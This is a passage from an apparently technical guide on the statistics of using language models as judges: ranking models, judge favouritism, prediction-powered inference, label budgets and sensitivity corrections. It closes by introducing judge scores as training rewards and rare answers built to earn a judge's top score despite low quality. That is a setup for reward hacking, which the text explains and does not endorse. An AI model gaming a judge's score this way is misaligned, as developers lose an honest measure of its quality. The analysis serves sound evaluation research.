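Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara simulated evaluations in *Characterizing the Confidence of Large Language Model-Based Automatic Evaluation Metrics* (2024), an early argument for using weak judges. They found that metrics with a low correlation with human ratings could still rank models with high confidence from a few hundred examples, and that a modestly larger test set could make up for a lower correlation. They checked the simulation against RoSE, a set of human ratings of summaries that Liu, Fabbri and colleagues collected.

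The judge without favourites gives a simple version of this trade-off. Let r be the correlation between judge and people among the answers of one model, and let d be the gap between two models, measured in standard deviations of those answers' human ratings. The difference between the judge's two averages then has a standard error of √(2/n)/r. For a 95% chance of the right order, the gap has to be 1.645 standard errors, so the number of answers per model is

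n = 2 × (1.645 / (d × r))²

| r within one model's answers | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 0.3 | Gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 541 | 1,503 | 13,528 |
| 0.45 | 107 | 297 | 2,672 |
| 0.7 | 44 | 123 | 1,104 |
| 1 | 22 | 60 | 541 |

A few hundred answers are enough for a judge with r = 0.45 to rank two models if the gap between them is at least 0.3. Halving either the correlation or the gap quadruples the number of answers needed. If both models answer the same prompts, the developer needs fewer answers, because differences in difficulty between prompts cancel out.

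All of this holds only if the judge's errors are unrelated to which model wrote the answer. The two judges in the example have the same item-level correlation but need very different numbers of answers, so a trade-off between correlation and sample size alone cannot account for favouritism. For a gap of 0.1, the judge with favourites picks the better model only 59% of the time, even with unlimited answers.

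*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) found that some judges ranked models well despite making many mistakes on individual answers. Nine models answered 400 trivia questions, and the judges marked each answer correct or incorrect. Mistral 7B, a small language model, scored 66 out of 100 on a measure of agreement with humans beyond chance, and a program that only searched the answer for the reference text scored 64. The best judges scored in the high 80s. Yet the two judges' rankings of the nine models correlated with the human ranking at 0.98 and 0.99, as well as GPT-4 Turbo's did.

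Thakur and colleagues compare such judges to a strict teacher who marks everyone down. But the test was fairly easy because the models ranged from Llama-2 7B to GPT-4 Turbo. Most judges still struggled to separate the weaker models.

A newer test, Mishler's *Even (very) noisy LLM evaluators are useful for improving AI agents*, compared variants of an AI agent, which is closer to a developer's everyday choice. It covered 25 combinations of prompt and model on each of five tasks, with 50 runs per variant, and a program measured the true result of each run. The publisher, TensorZero, makes software for building AI applications, so it has an interest in a favourable result.

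| Task | ρ for single runs, within a variant | ρ for variants' averages | Pairs of variants ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld (navigation) | 0.81 | 0.98 | 97% |
| Wordle (word puzzle) | 0.38 | 0.88 | 87% |
| Extracting names | 0.27 | 0.79 | 82% |
| Extracting contract data | 0.24 | 0.38 | 64% |
| Business management | 0.19 | 0.45 | 64% |

Averaging helped on every task, but by very different amounts. The two extraction tasks have almost the same correlation for single runs, but 0.79 and 0.38 for averages. Either the variants in the contract task were closer in quality or the evaluator favoured some of them. The correlations alone don't show which.

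### Favouritism in large comparisons

*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) is the largest of these studies. They used 48 judges to score the answers of 63 models to 500 prompts. Forty of the judges came from pairing each of ten language models with each of four ways of asking for a verdict. The other eight were reward models, which developers train to predict which answers people prefer. They then compared each judge's ranking of the models with the ranking from Chatbot Arena votes. The best judge, Qwen2.5-72B, reached a τ of 0.83, which without ties means that it ordered about nine in ten pairs of models as voters did. Several reward models with only 8 billion parameters did almost as well.

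Gera and colleagues define a judge's bias towards a model as the difference between the model's win rate according to the judge and according to voters, averaged over its opponents. They first adjust for many judges' tendency to exaggerate the gap between strong and weak models, which rarely changes the ranking. Judges often shared the remaining biases for or against particular models. For example, many judges ranked Athene-70B first, and GPT-4-0613 had a median rank of 38th among the judges, although voters ranked it 27th. The judges did not consistently favour the model they were built on.

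Judges whose bias varied more between models ranked the models less accurately (r = −0.56). This correlation is partly arithmetic, because both quantities measure distance from the same human votes. The voters also judged different prompts from the 500 the judges saw, so some of the apparent bias may reflect the difference in prompts.

The judges that scored best on single answers were not always the best at ranking models. Gera and colleagues found this when they compared their results with an established item-level benchmark. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, found the same even when they used one dataset for both tests. Aggregating the verdicts by model substantially changed the order of the judges.

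The correlation also depends on how the developer aggregates the judge's scores. When Llama-3.1-70B scored answers to one set of prompts, ranking 18 models by average score gave a ρ of 0.56 with the human ranking. Converting the same scores into wins and losses on each prompt raised ρ to 0.88. Gao and colleagues explain that smaller judges gave most answers very similar scores, and that comparing answers within a prompt preserves the slight differences.

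A judge can misrank models even if it scores them all by the same rule. Suppose it gives poor answers a 1, fair answers a 1.2 and good answers a 3, while people use 1, 2 and 3. Model A writes only fair answers, and model B writes 40% good and 60% poor ones. People's averages are 2 for A and 1.8 for B, but the judge's are 1.2 and 1.8, and scoring more answers won't correct the order. With two labels this can't happen, as long as the judge scores good answers higher than bad ones on average. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) shows more generally that scoring every model by the same rule is enough to identify the ranking with two score levels, but not with three or more.

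Changing the judge can show how much a ranking depends on the judge. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), five judges scored models on MT-Bench, and three different models came first depending on the judge. Qwen tied for first when it judged itself, although the panel as a whole ranked it last. On a second benchmark, MindEval, four of the five judges gave identical rankings. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which tests marketing ideas, reports that judges' correlations with human rankings were typically no higher than 0.35, and advises against using judges to select models for that work.

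### Five judges and 4,000 human votes

The most direct test so far is *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, November 2026). The study was preregistered, meaning that the researchers fixed their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the main results. It used 4,000 "battles" from Chatbot Arena, covering nine models and 33 of the 36 possible pairs. In each battle, a user had seen two anonymous models' answers to a prompt and voted for one. Five judges then compared the same answers in both orders. If a judge picked different winners in the two orders, the battle counted as a tie.

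Han and Kim expected low agreement on single battles but stable rankings. Specifically, they predicted a median κ below 0.6 and a median τ above 0.8. The median κ was 0.22, as they expected, but the median τ was only 0.67, with a 95% interval of 0.56 to 0.72. They also looked at the 23 pairs for which human votes showed a significant winner:

| Judge | κ | τ | Significant, same winner as voters | Significant, other winner | Not significant |
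|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 17 | 2 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 15 | 2 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| Majority of the five | 0.27 | 0.78 | 20 | 1 | 2 |

The values of κ are low partly because each battle has only one vote, which may be unusual. Flash-Lite, Haiku and Luna all disagreed with the voter on 15.8% of the battles in which none of them declared a tie, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. Either an unusual vote or a bias shared by the judges could make all three disagree with the voter, and one vote per battle is not enough to tell which is the cause.

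Averaging 25 verdicts per pair was enough for two judges, Haiku and Flash-Lite, to find the voters' winner reliably for 22 of the 23 pairs. With human votes, eight pairs required 50 or more. Among the other judges, Sonnet failed to match the voters' choice reliably for six pairs, Opus for eight and Luna for 16, even with up to 100 verdicts per pair.

Han and Kim also tested whether random mistakes could explain the differences in τ. They kept each judge's share of ties and its rate of agreement with voters, but placed its disagreements at random. For all five judges, the real τ was within the 95% range that this produced. Random mistakes pull every win rate towards 50%, so close models easily swap ranks. With nine models, each pair that changes order moves τ by 0.056, so the gap between 0.89 and 0.67 is only four pairs. A τ of 0.67 could therefore come from a judge that makes random mistakes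 or from one that consistently favours certain models.

The individual pairs are better evidence. Random mistakes weaken a win rate, but they should turn it into a significant win for the other model in at most 2.5% of pairs, or less than one pair in 23. Luna produced seven such reversals, so its disagreement with voters must be largely systematic.

The study's comparison of providers also suggests that the judges' mistakes weren't all random. Han and Kim measured how much more often each judge chose a provider's models than voters did, counting a win as 1. Luna, an OpenAI model, scored Anthropic's models 0.245 higher than voters did. Random mistakes would have raised those scores somewhat, because voters ranked the three Anthropic models last. But random mistakes can't explain the results for Google. They should have lowered the scores of its models, which voters ranked first and fourth,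 yet four of the five judges scored them 0.08 to 0.16 higher than voters did.

Developers without human labels sometimes repeat a comparison with a judge from another company. In this study, doing so helped mainly by showing that Luna was unreliable. Haiku and Luna agreed on a winner for eight of the 23 pairs and were right on seven of them. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 and were wrong on one, so combining them added nothing. A developer who saw only that two judges agreed could not have distinguished between these cases.

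The results depend heavily on Luna, which ran with its reasoning turned off. Han and Kim also dropped a sixth judge for practical reasons after seeing the results for the three Anthropic models. The voters are sometimes wrong. The larger Claude models agreed with them less than Haiku did, possibly because the larger models give more weight to correctness than to presentation. Such disagreement is still an error if a developer wants to know what users will prefer.

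### Models that are close in quality

A high system-level correlation over a varied set of models mostly reflects easy comparisons between models that differ widely in quality. If the developer's models in the worked example are more similar, with a standard deviation in quality of 0.1 instead of 0.3, the item-level correlation hardly changes, from 0.46 to about 0.45. But with 1,000 answers per model, the system-level correlation falls from 0.97 to 0.82 without favouritism and from 0.70 to 0.31 with it.

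Gao and colleagues measured this decline. Over all 18 models, their best combination of judge and method had a ρ of 0.96 with Chatbot Arena. They then recalculated τ on pairs of models with similar Arena ratings, and almost every judge did much worse. With GPT-4o as the judge on one set of prompts, τ fell by 0.25 when they kept only pairs within about 40 rating points. On the Arena's scale, a 40-point lead means people prefer the higher-rated model about 56% of the time. The team had already removed pairs that were too close to separate using the human votes, so noise in the human ranking is unlikely to be the main cause.

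Developers routinely compare similar models, for example when choosing between two training runs of the same model. In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) criticise the usual validation of judges because it differs substantially from this use.

Telling close models apart also takes many comparisons. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) studied benchmarks in which a judge compares every model with one fixed model, the anchor. A prompt helps to separate models A and B only if their results against the anchor differ. If A does better on 55% of such prompts, 617 of them are needed for an 80% chance of a significant result in a one-sided test. Depending on the anchor, 39% to 55% of prompts did not separate the two models, so the benchmark would need 1,012 to 1,372 prompts in total. The benchmark they studied,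 Arena-Hard-v2.0, has 750. If A does better on 60% of the prompts that separate the models, a total of 251 to 341 is enough.

The choice of anchor mattered about as much as the choice of judge. With DeepSeek-v3 as the judge, τ with the human ranking ranged from 0.32 to 0.58 depending on the anchor. The worst anchor was o3, the strongest model in the set, because on about 500 of the prompts it beat every other model. These sample sizes apply to finding which model the judge prefers, which may not be the one people prefer.

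### Choosing the best of many candidates

A developer may have dozens of candidates, such as versions of a prompt, and want only a good one. A weak judge can then be valuable. Let r be the system-level correlation, σ the standard deviation of the candidates' true quality and K the number of candidates. The expected gain from picking the candidate with the highest judge average follows in three steps:

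1. Express each judge average as z, the number of standard deviations above the mean of all candidates.
2. If true quality rises in a straight line with z, a candidate with a given z is on average r × σ × z better than the mean candidate.
3. The chosen candidate has the largest z of the K. If z is normally distributed, the expected value of this maximum is a known number, E[max of K]: 0.56 for two candidates, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for 50.

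The result is

expected gain = r × E[max of K] × σ

With σ = 0.3, as in the worked example, the gains over picking a candidate at random are:

| System-level correlation | K = 2 | K = 10 | K = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| 0.97 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

Choosing the best of 50 candidates with a judge whose correlation is 0.3 gains more than choosing the better of two with a perfect judge. The formula requires the system-level correlation, because the two judges in the worked example have the same item-level correlation of 0.46, but choosing among ten candidates gains 0.45 with one and 0.32 with the other.

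In 1939 the personnel psychologists H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell published tables showing what share of the people hired using a test would turn out to be suitable, given the test's correlation with job performance, the share of applicants who are suitable and the share who are hired. If half of the applicants are suitable and the correlation is 0.3, hiring the top tenth by test score gives 71% suitable employees. Hiring the top nine-tenths gives 52%, barely better than the 50% expected from hiring at random. A test this weak is therefore useful mainly to employers who have many applicants per job.

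Hubert Brogden added in 1946 that an imperfect test's correlation is the share of a perfect test's gain that it achieves, as in the formula above. Psychologists had often judged tests by r², which makes a test with a correlation of 0.3 look 9% as good as a perfect one instead of 30%. Brogden later included the cost of testing, since a small gain per employee can be worth less than the tests cost.

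The gain is an average, so the method suits choices where mistakes do little harm. With a correlation of 0.3 and 50 candidates, the chosen candidate would still be worse than average about a quarter of the time. That is acceptable for a draft prompt that the developer can replace next week, but not for the only model a hospital will use. The winner's score will also overstate its quality. With ten candidates and the judge that is biased toward certain candidates, the winner's average score is expected to be 0.66 above the mean, while its true quality is expected to be only 0.32 above it.

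The assumptions matter most at the top of the ranking. The line in step 2 may flatten there if the judge's scores don't separate very good candidates from excellent ones. Normality fails if a few candidates score very high because of a feature that raises the judge's score but that people don't like, such as great length. Choosing from more candidates then makes it more likely that the winner is one of these. The risk is even greater when a model is trained to maximize the judge's score.

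The formula is also no guide to choosing between two models known to be close in quality, because for K = 2 it averages over random pairs, many of which are far apart. When a developer is deciding whether to replace a model with a slightly different one, a judge biased toward particular models may do little better than chance.

### What to measure

No single item-level correlation is enough for ranking models. The developer should decide how small a difference between models matters, then check the judge on pairs of models that differ by about that much. The share of those pairs that the judge puts in the same order as people do is more relevant than a τ over models of all kinds. If the final comparison will include models from different providers, the pairs should too, since the judge may favour some providers more than others.

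The developer also needs to estimate the judge's error for each model. People rate a random sample of every model's answers, and the developer subtracts the human rating from the judge's score for each answer and averages the differences by model. An equal average error for all models doesn't change their ranking. If the averages vary more than random error can explain, the judge is biased towards some models. In the worked example with ten models, 100 labelled answers per model would detect this bias about 80% of the time, while ten per model would detect it only about 13% of the time. The estimates apply only to the models tested, so a new model needs its own labels.

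Human labels can also help correct the ranking. *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (2024) combines a few human comparisons with many by a judge and gives each model a set of possible ranks. But for two close models, measuring the judge's error may be harder than comparing the models directly. In the worked example, with 100 labelled answers from each model, the standard error is 0.28 for the difference in the judge's average errors and 0.14 for the difference in the models' average human ratings.

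## How much a judge adds to a small set of human labels

A developer can use a judge without trusting its scores. The judge scores every answer, and people label a random sample of them. The developer estimates the judge's average error from that sample and subtracts it from the judge's average score on all the answers. Machine-learning researchers have called this prediction-powered inference (PPI) since 2023. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *No Free Lunch* that survey statisticians already had the same formula, known in their field as the difference estimator.

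### Subtracting the judge's average error

Suppose a developer wants to know the average human rating, from 0 to 10, of a large pool of answers. The judge scores the whole pool, and a person rates five answers drawn at random:

| Answer | Human rating | Judge's score | Judge minus human |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| E | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Average | 5.6 | 6.8 | 1.2 |

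The judge's average score for the unlabelled answers is 6.3. On the five labelled answers, the judge scored an average of 1.2 points higher than the person did, so the corrected estimate is 6.3 − 1.2 = 5.1. This is below the person's average of 5.6 because the judge scored the labelled answers higher than the rest (6.8 against 6.3), which suggests that the sample happened to contain better answers than usual. The same estimate can be written as 5.6 + (6.3 − 6.8).

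If the labelled answers are a random sample, this estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, but a noisy judge makes it imprecise. When the judge's scores and the human ratings have equal variance and a correlation of r, the variance of the differences between them is 2(1 − r) times that of the human ratings. At r = 0.45 it is 1.1 times as large, so the developer would get a more precise estimate by using the human ratings alone.

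A refinement called PPI++ solves this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on unlabelled answers − judge's average on labelled answers)

The best λ is the covariance of the human and judge scores divided by the variance of the judge's scores, with a small adjustment if the unlabelled pool is not much larger than the labelled sample. In the example, λ is 0.61 and the estimate is 5.6 − 0.61 × 0.5 = 5.3. If the judge is useless, λ is close to 0 and the estimate stays close to the human average. Weighting also improves the comparison of two close models at the end of the previous section. With λ = 0.2 and many judge scores, its standard error would be 0.13, slightly below the 0.14 from human ratings alone.

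Because the developer has to estimate λ from the same few labels, PPI++ does not always beat human labels alone. Mani and colleagues show that for normally distributed scores, it does so only if the correlation is above 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of labels. The threshold is 0.10 with 100 labels, 0.19 with 30 and 0.28 with 15. They also find that the usual interval, which treats λ as known, tends to be too narrow. The developer can avoid this by estimating λ on each half of the labels and applying it to the other, but this raises the threshold to 0.14 with 100 labels and 0.43 with 15.

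### The effective number of labels

If people label N_lab answers out of N, the weighted estimate is as precise as one from a larger number of human labels without a judge:

N_eff = N_lab / (1 − ρ²(1 − N_lab/N))

Here ρ stands for whichever correlation suits the calculation, which for an average is Pearson's r. For 100 labels the formula gives:

| Correlation | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 | Unlimited judge scores | Narrowing of the interval at N = 1,000 |
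|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 109 | 110 | 110 | 4% |
| 0.45 | 122 | 125 | 125 | 10% |
| 0.7 | 179 | 194 | 196 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 369 | 505 | 526 | 48% |

A judge with a correlation of 0.45 therefore adds as much precision as about 22 extra human labels, and scoring more answers with it hardly helps. Even with a correlation of 0.9, the developer still needs human labels, because their number limits the precision.

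This formula uses the square of the correlation, while the gain from choosing the best of many candidates is proportional to the correlation itself. They differ because that gain is measured in points on the rating scale, while the number of labels needed for a given precision depends on variance, which is measured in squared points. A judge accounts for a share ρ² of the variance in human ratings, so a correlation of 0.3 reduces the number of labels needed by at most 9%.

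Squaring the correlation also removes its sign. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) note in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* that an automatic score with a negative correlation can still save labels, because λ becomes negative too. But choosing candidates by that score would select the worst ones.

### Which correlation to use

Pearson's r is the right choice for averages because the correction uses a straight line to predict human ratings from judge scores. Suppose people rate five answers 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the judge gives them 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. Spearman's ρ is 1, which would suggest that the judge makes human labels almost unnecessary. But Pearson's r is 0.93, so the judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most 87%. Taking logarithms of the judge's scores would remove this limit by making the relationship linear, but a developer should choose such a transformation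 using separate data.

The correlation also has to be with the label used for the quantity being estimated. In the running example, if the developer counts poor, fair and good as 0, 1 and 2 and the judge's scores are roughly normal, r is about 0.45, the same as ρ. To estimate the share of good answers, the developer needs the correlation with a label that is 1 for good and 0 otherwise, which is about 0.36 under the same assumptions. With 10,000 answers, the 100 labels and the judge's scores together are then about as precise as 115 labels alone, and the margin of error on a 20% share shrinks from 7.8 percentage points to 7.3.

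To compare two models on the same prompts, the developer needs the correlation between the difference in people's ratings of the two answers and the difference in the judge's. Gao and colleagues average the square of this correlation over all pairs of systems and propose ranking automatic metrics by the result. The correlation between differences can be much smaller than the pooled one. In Landesberg's study, GPT-5's correlation was 0.47 pooled and 0.27 within prompts, so using it as a judge would save about 22% of the labels needed to estimate an average but only about 7% of those needed for a comparison.

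Spearman's ρ applies to two common rank-based tests, the Mann–Whitney test for separate groups and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for paired scores. These tests use an answer's position in the sample, so the judge helps to the extent that it predicts positions. For paired scores, ρ must be calculated from the differences within pairs. It is exact only when the groups are equally good, but the loss from using it for small and medium differences between groups is under 2%.

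### Tests on raw judge scores

Many researchers validate a judge on a small labelled set, report good agreement, and then run significance tests on its raw scores as if people had given them. Ian Arawjo tested this practice in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, which presents evalstats, a free Python package with PPI-corrected versions of nine common tests. The simulations compared groups of equal true quality, so every significant difference was false. The judge made random errors and also favoured some groups over others.

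On five-point rating scales, the raw scores gave the most false positives when agreement between the judge and people, measured by quadratic weighted κ or the intraclass correlation, was between 0.80 and 0.90. The false-positive rate returned to the expected 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. On continuous scores, the rate rose steadily with Pearson's r. With yes/no labels, higher κ lowered the rate, but it could still be about 37% at a κ of 0.81. The corrected tests stayed close to 5% throughout.

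A simpler calculation shows why. Suppose two models are equally good, the judge scores 200 answers from each, and it favours one of them by 0.3 standard deviations of the human ratings. A t-test on the judge's scores then reports a significant difference at these rates:

| Correlation between judge and people within each model's answers | False findings |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9% |
| 0.45 | 27% |
| 0.7 | 56% |
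| 0.9 | 77% |

The favouritism is the same in every row. Less random error raises the correlation but also makes the false difference stand out more. On rating scales, the risk falls again near perfect agreement because the scores of a judge with almost no random error and a bias of less than half a point round back to the human ones. On seven-point scales, half a point is smaller relative to the spread of the ratings, and the risk peaked at a higher correlation, 0.92–0.95.

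These results depend on the biases Arawjo simulated, which were 0.03, 0.07 and 0.30 standard deviations. In the calculation above, with a correlation of 0.9, a bias of 0.07 would give 10% false findings and a bias of 0.03 only 6%. With 10,000 answers per model, even a bias of 0.03 would give 48%. The largest simulated bias is plausible, since four of the five judges in Han and Kim's study favoured Google's models by roughly 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations.

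The simulations also vary bias and random error separately. Among real judges, those that agree better with people may also be less biased, so the simulations don't show that a judge with an agreement of 0.85 is more dangerous than one with 0.40. It is sounder to conclude that agreement puts no useful limit on favouritism. Arawjo's check on real judge scores is weaker evidence about how often raw scores mislead. The uncorrected tests gave false findings in 57% to 97% of cases on average, but Arawjo had a different judge score each group, which is a much harsher test than ordinary practice.

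### A false finding with "substantial agreement"

One demonstration used real scores for 860 essays on four topics by students in the United States who were learning English. Trained raters had scored every essay from 1 to 5, and the averages for the four topics were nearly equal, between 3.06 and 3.15 (p = 0.47 for any difference). A single panel of six language models also scored every essay, and Arawjo averaged the models' scores.

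On a random 30 essays per topic, the judges' average had a weighted κ of 0.66 with the human ratings, which is "substantial" agreement on Landis and Koch's scale. A researcher could report that figure and then test the judge scores for all 860 essays for differences between topics. The test gives p = 0.0002, and three of the six pairs of topics differ significantly. But the judges overrated the essays on one topic, "Being busy", by 0.15 points and underrated those on distance learning by 0.06.

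The corrected test, which combines the same judge scores with the 120 human labels, is not significant (p = 0.31). Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 random draws of essays to label. The corrected procedure produced a publishable false finding, with both the overall test and at least one pair significant, in 3.7% of draws. Using the human labels alone gave the same rate. The raw judge scores don't depend on the draw, so they gave the false finding every time.

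Arawjo picked these topics because the human averages were so close, so the example shows that such errors happen but not how common they are. Bias can also hide a real improvement. In a second demonstration, with simulated data, a judge's scores favored long answers and showed no benefit from a prompt that made feedback shorter and better, although their intraclass correlation with human scores was 0.83. With 15 human labels per version, the corrected estimate was a gain of 1.43 points out of 25, close to the true 1.5.

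### How good the judge has to be

Arawjo recommends aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 (a correlation of about 0.63) and not using a judge with a ρ² below 0.2 (about 0.45). In simulations, a judge with a ρ² of 0.4 multiplied the effective number of labels by about 1.5, and never by less than 1.36. At 0.2, the multiplier could be as low as 1.06. The running example is right at the lower threshold.

Several of the real judge-score datasets used to check the package would fail. Pooled over judges, the correlation with human labels was 0.82 for app reviews and 0.73 for privacy ratings, but 0.25 or less for chatbot comparisons, translations and decisions on conference papers.

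The thresholds are rules of thumb based on cost, and a developer with different costs should choose others. At the price per label that Unell and colleagues assumed for medical experts, the 22 extra labels at a correlation of 0.45 are worth about $900, and scoring 1,000 short answers with a language model may cost far less. But with 30 labels and 300 judge scores, even a ρ² of 0.4 adds only 17 effective labels.

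A hundred labels are usually too few to show whether a judge meets the upper threshold. The observed r has to be at least 0.74 with 100 labels, or 0.81 with 30, for the whole 95% interval to lie above 0.63. An observed r of 0.63 on 100 answers is compatible with a ρ² from 0.25 to 0.54. For the running example the range is 0.08 to 0.35, so the judge is probably below the upper threshold but could be well above or below the lower one.

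A corrected interval is valid whether the judge is good or bad, and its width reflects how much the judge helped. With 100 labels, λ can discount a poor judge with little loss of precision. Uncertainty about ρ² therefore matters mainly in advance, when the developer is deciding whether to build the judge and how many labels to buy.

The method becomes fragile with fewer labels, so Arawjo sets a minimum of 15 per model or condition and a target of 30. The package pulls λ towards a value that depends on how often the judge is informative in resamples of the labelled answers, and widens the interval to allow for error in λ. If the judge happens to match people on all 30 labelled answers, the correction still treats it as perfect. To address this, Arawjo suggests adding two invented answers per condition and disclosing them. The judge's score is too high on one and too low on the other, each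 by the smallest possible step.

The correction also assumes that the answers people label are chosen at random. If people label only suspicious or borderline answers, some corrected tests give too many false positives, although paired tests remained fairly reliable. Most PPI methods also assume that the choice of what to label does not depend on earlier results. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) relaxes this assumption for rankings in which a program uses earlier votes to pick the next pair of models to compare.

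### Planning the number of human reviews

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, approaches the same problem from the other end. The developer first works out how many human ratings, n*, the study would need without a judge. Solving the effective-sample formula for the number of labels then gives

n = n* × (1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ² × n*/N)

A study that would need 200 human ratings without a judge needs 60/0.93, or 65, if ρ² is 0.7 and the judge scores 2,000 answers. The number cannot fall below 60, however many answers the judge scores.

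The plan depends on the assumed value of ρ². If ρ² is actually 0.5, those 65 ratings are equivalent to 126 instead of 200. A pilot study with 30 labels and an observed ρ² of 0.7 gives an interval for ρ² from about 0.47 to 0.85, and at the lower limit the main study needs about 110 ratings. Kim advises planning with a deliberately low value of ρ².

Developers can also label more heavily where the judge is less reliable. In one of Kim's examples, the judge's ρ² is 0.8 on one half of 1,000 answers and 0.3 on the other. To match the precision of 200 human ratings, the best plan takes 94 labels, 33 from the first half and 61 from the second. Sampling both halves at the same rate would take about 101. Across Kim's examples the saving was at most 12.9%, so an equal rate is a reasonable default. Labelling the first half more heavily wastes labels. A plan with 150 labels from the first half and 45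 from the second is no more precise than the plan with 94.

### When the judge is weaker than the model

A developer evaluating a new model often has only older or smaller models to use as judges. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved that such a judge can at best double the effective number of human labels. The theorem applies when every answer is either right or wrong, the judge marks it as one or the other, and those marks are correct at least half the time but no more often than the model's answers are.

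Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge marks 900 of the answers correctly. The value of the judge depends on its 100 mistakes:

- If it accepts all 100 wrong answers, it marks everything as right and adds nothing, despite 90% agreement with people.
- If it accepts 50 wrong answers and rejects 50 right ones, ρ² is 0.20 and the labels are worth at most 25% more.
- If it catches every wrong answer but also rejects 100 right ones, ρ² is 0.44 and the labels are worth at most 80% more.

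In this last and best case, ρ² approaches 0.5 as the model nears perfect accuracy, which gives the factor of two. The judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model, so it can raise as many false alarms as there are model errors. Dorner and colleagues also prove that no other unbiased method based only on the two sets of marks can beat weighted PPI here.

The limit rises as the judge improves. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model can at most quadruple the effective number of labels. The theorem therefore does little to limit the gain on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. For ratings such as poor, fair and good, there is no share of correct answers to compare with the judge's accuracy, so the developer has to rely on the measured correlation.

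In experiments on multiple-choice questions and chatbot conversations, the possible gain stayed below a factor of two, often well below, for almost every combination of judge and model, even when the judge was somewhat stronger than the model. The clear exception was Llama-2 7B, a weak model judged by much stronger ones. Letting a judge give probabilities instead of yes/no marks helped, but the gain remained below two for the strongest models. These experiments used models from 2024 and earlier, but the theorem depends only on how the judge's error rate compares with the model's.

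### Correcting for sensitivity and specificity

PPI needs new labels for every pool of answers, because the judge's average error changes with the mix of good and bad ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend an older correction for yes/no labels that avoids this. It uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity:

true share = (share the judge marks + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

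The earlier judge of dangerous answers had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It flagged 5.85% of answers when only 1% were dangerous. The formula gives (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1)/0.85 = 0.01, which is the true share.

The formula based on error rates works better than subtracting the judge's average error when the share of correct answers changes. Suppose a judge recognises 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, and the developer labels a set in which half are correct. The judge overestimates the share of correct answers in that set by 10 percentage points. In a new batch with 25% correct, the judge's estimate is 45%, so subtracting the old error gives 35%. The formula based on error rates still gives 25%.

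This correction gives a less precise estimate. Lee and colleagues show that, for a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, it can be more precise than human labels alone only if both are above about 85%. If both are 90%, the true share must also be between 17% and 83%. The correction therefore works worst for rare cases. With 1,000 random labels and a very large pool, the standard error for the 1% share of dangerous answers would be 0.31 percentage points from the labels alone, 0.29 with weighted PPI and 0.81 with this correction.

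Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels produce an interval narrower than 0.1. In that example, a judge with a specificity of 70% marks 30% of answers correct, as it would if none were correct, so the estimated share of correct answers is 0. If half of the answers were correct, their formula would give an interval about 0.18 wide, compared with 0.14 from labelling 200 answers directly.

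This correction therefore suits a developer who monitors many batches with one old set of labels. It assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, which may not be true. If a new model's wrong answers are more plausible than the old model's, the judge will accept more of them, and the developer can detect the change only by collecting new human labels.

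## What correlation is enough for a training signal

Training a model on a judge's scores changes the model's outputs, unlike using the judge only to compare finished models. The outputs soon differ from those on which the developer measured the correlation, so a ρ of 0.45, or even 0.9, may no longer hold.

### How a score becomes a reward

The simplest method is best-of-N sampling. The model writes N answers to a prompt, the judge scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. The model stays the same unless the developer then trains it on the selected answers.

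Reinforcement learning (RL) changes the model directly. In a common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes a group of answers to one prompt and each answer's score becomes its reward:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If four answers score 4, 6, 6 and 8, their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. If all four score 6, the model learns nothing from them, so a coarse judge that often gives tied scores wastes part of the training.

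Only differences between answers to the same prompt affect the advantages, so the relevant correlation for GPT-5 in Landesberg's study is the within-prompt 0.27, not the pooled 0.47.

Developers often penalize the model during training for moving away from the starting model. The usual measure of that distance is the KL divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between an output's new and old probabilities. The penalty limits how much the outputs change, but the model can't improve without some change.

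### Rare answers that fool the judge

Suppose that in 99% of a model's answers, quality and judge scores are normally distributed and correlate at r. The other 1% are two standard deviations below average in quality but contain something that earns the judge's top score.

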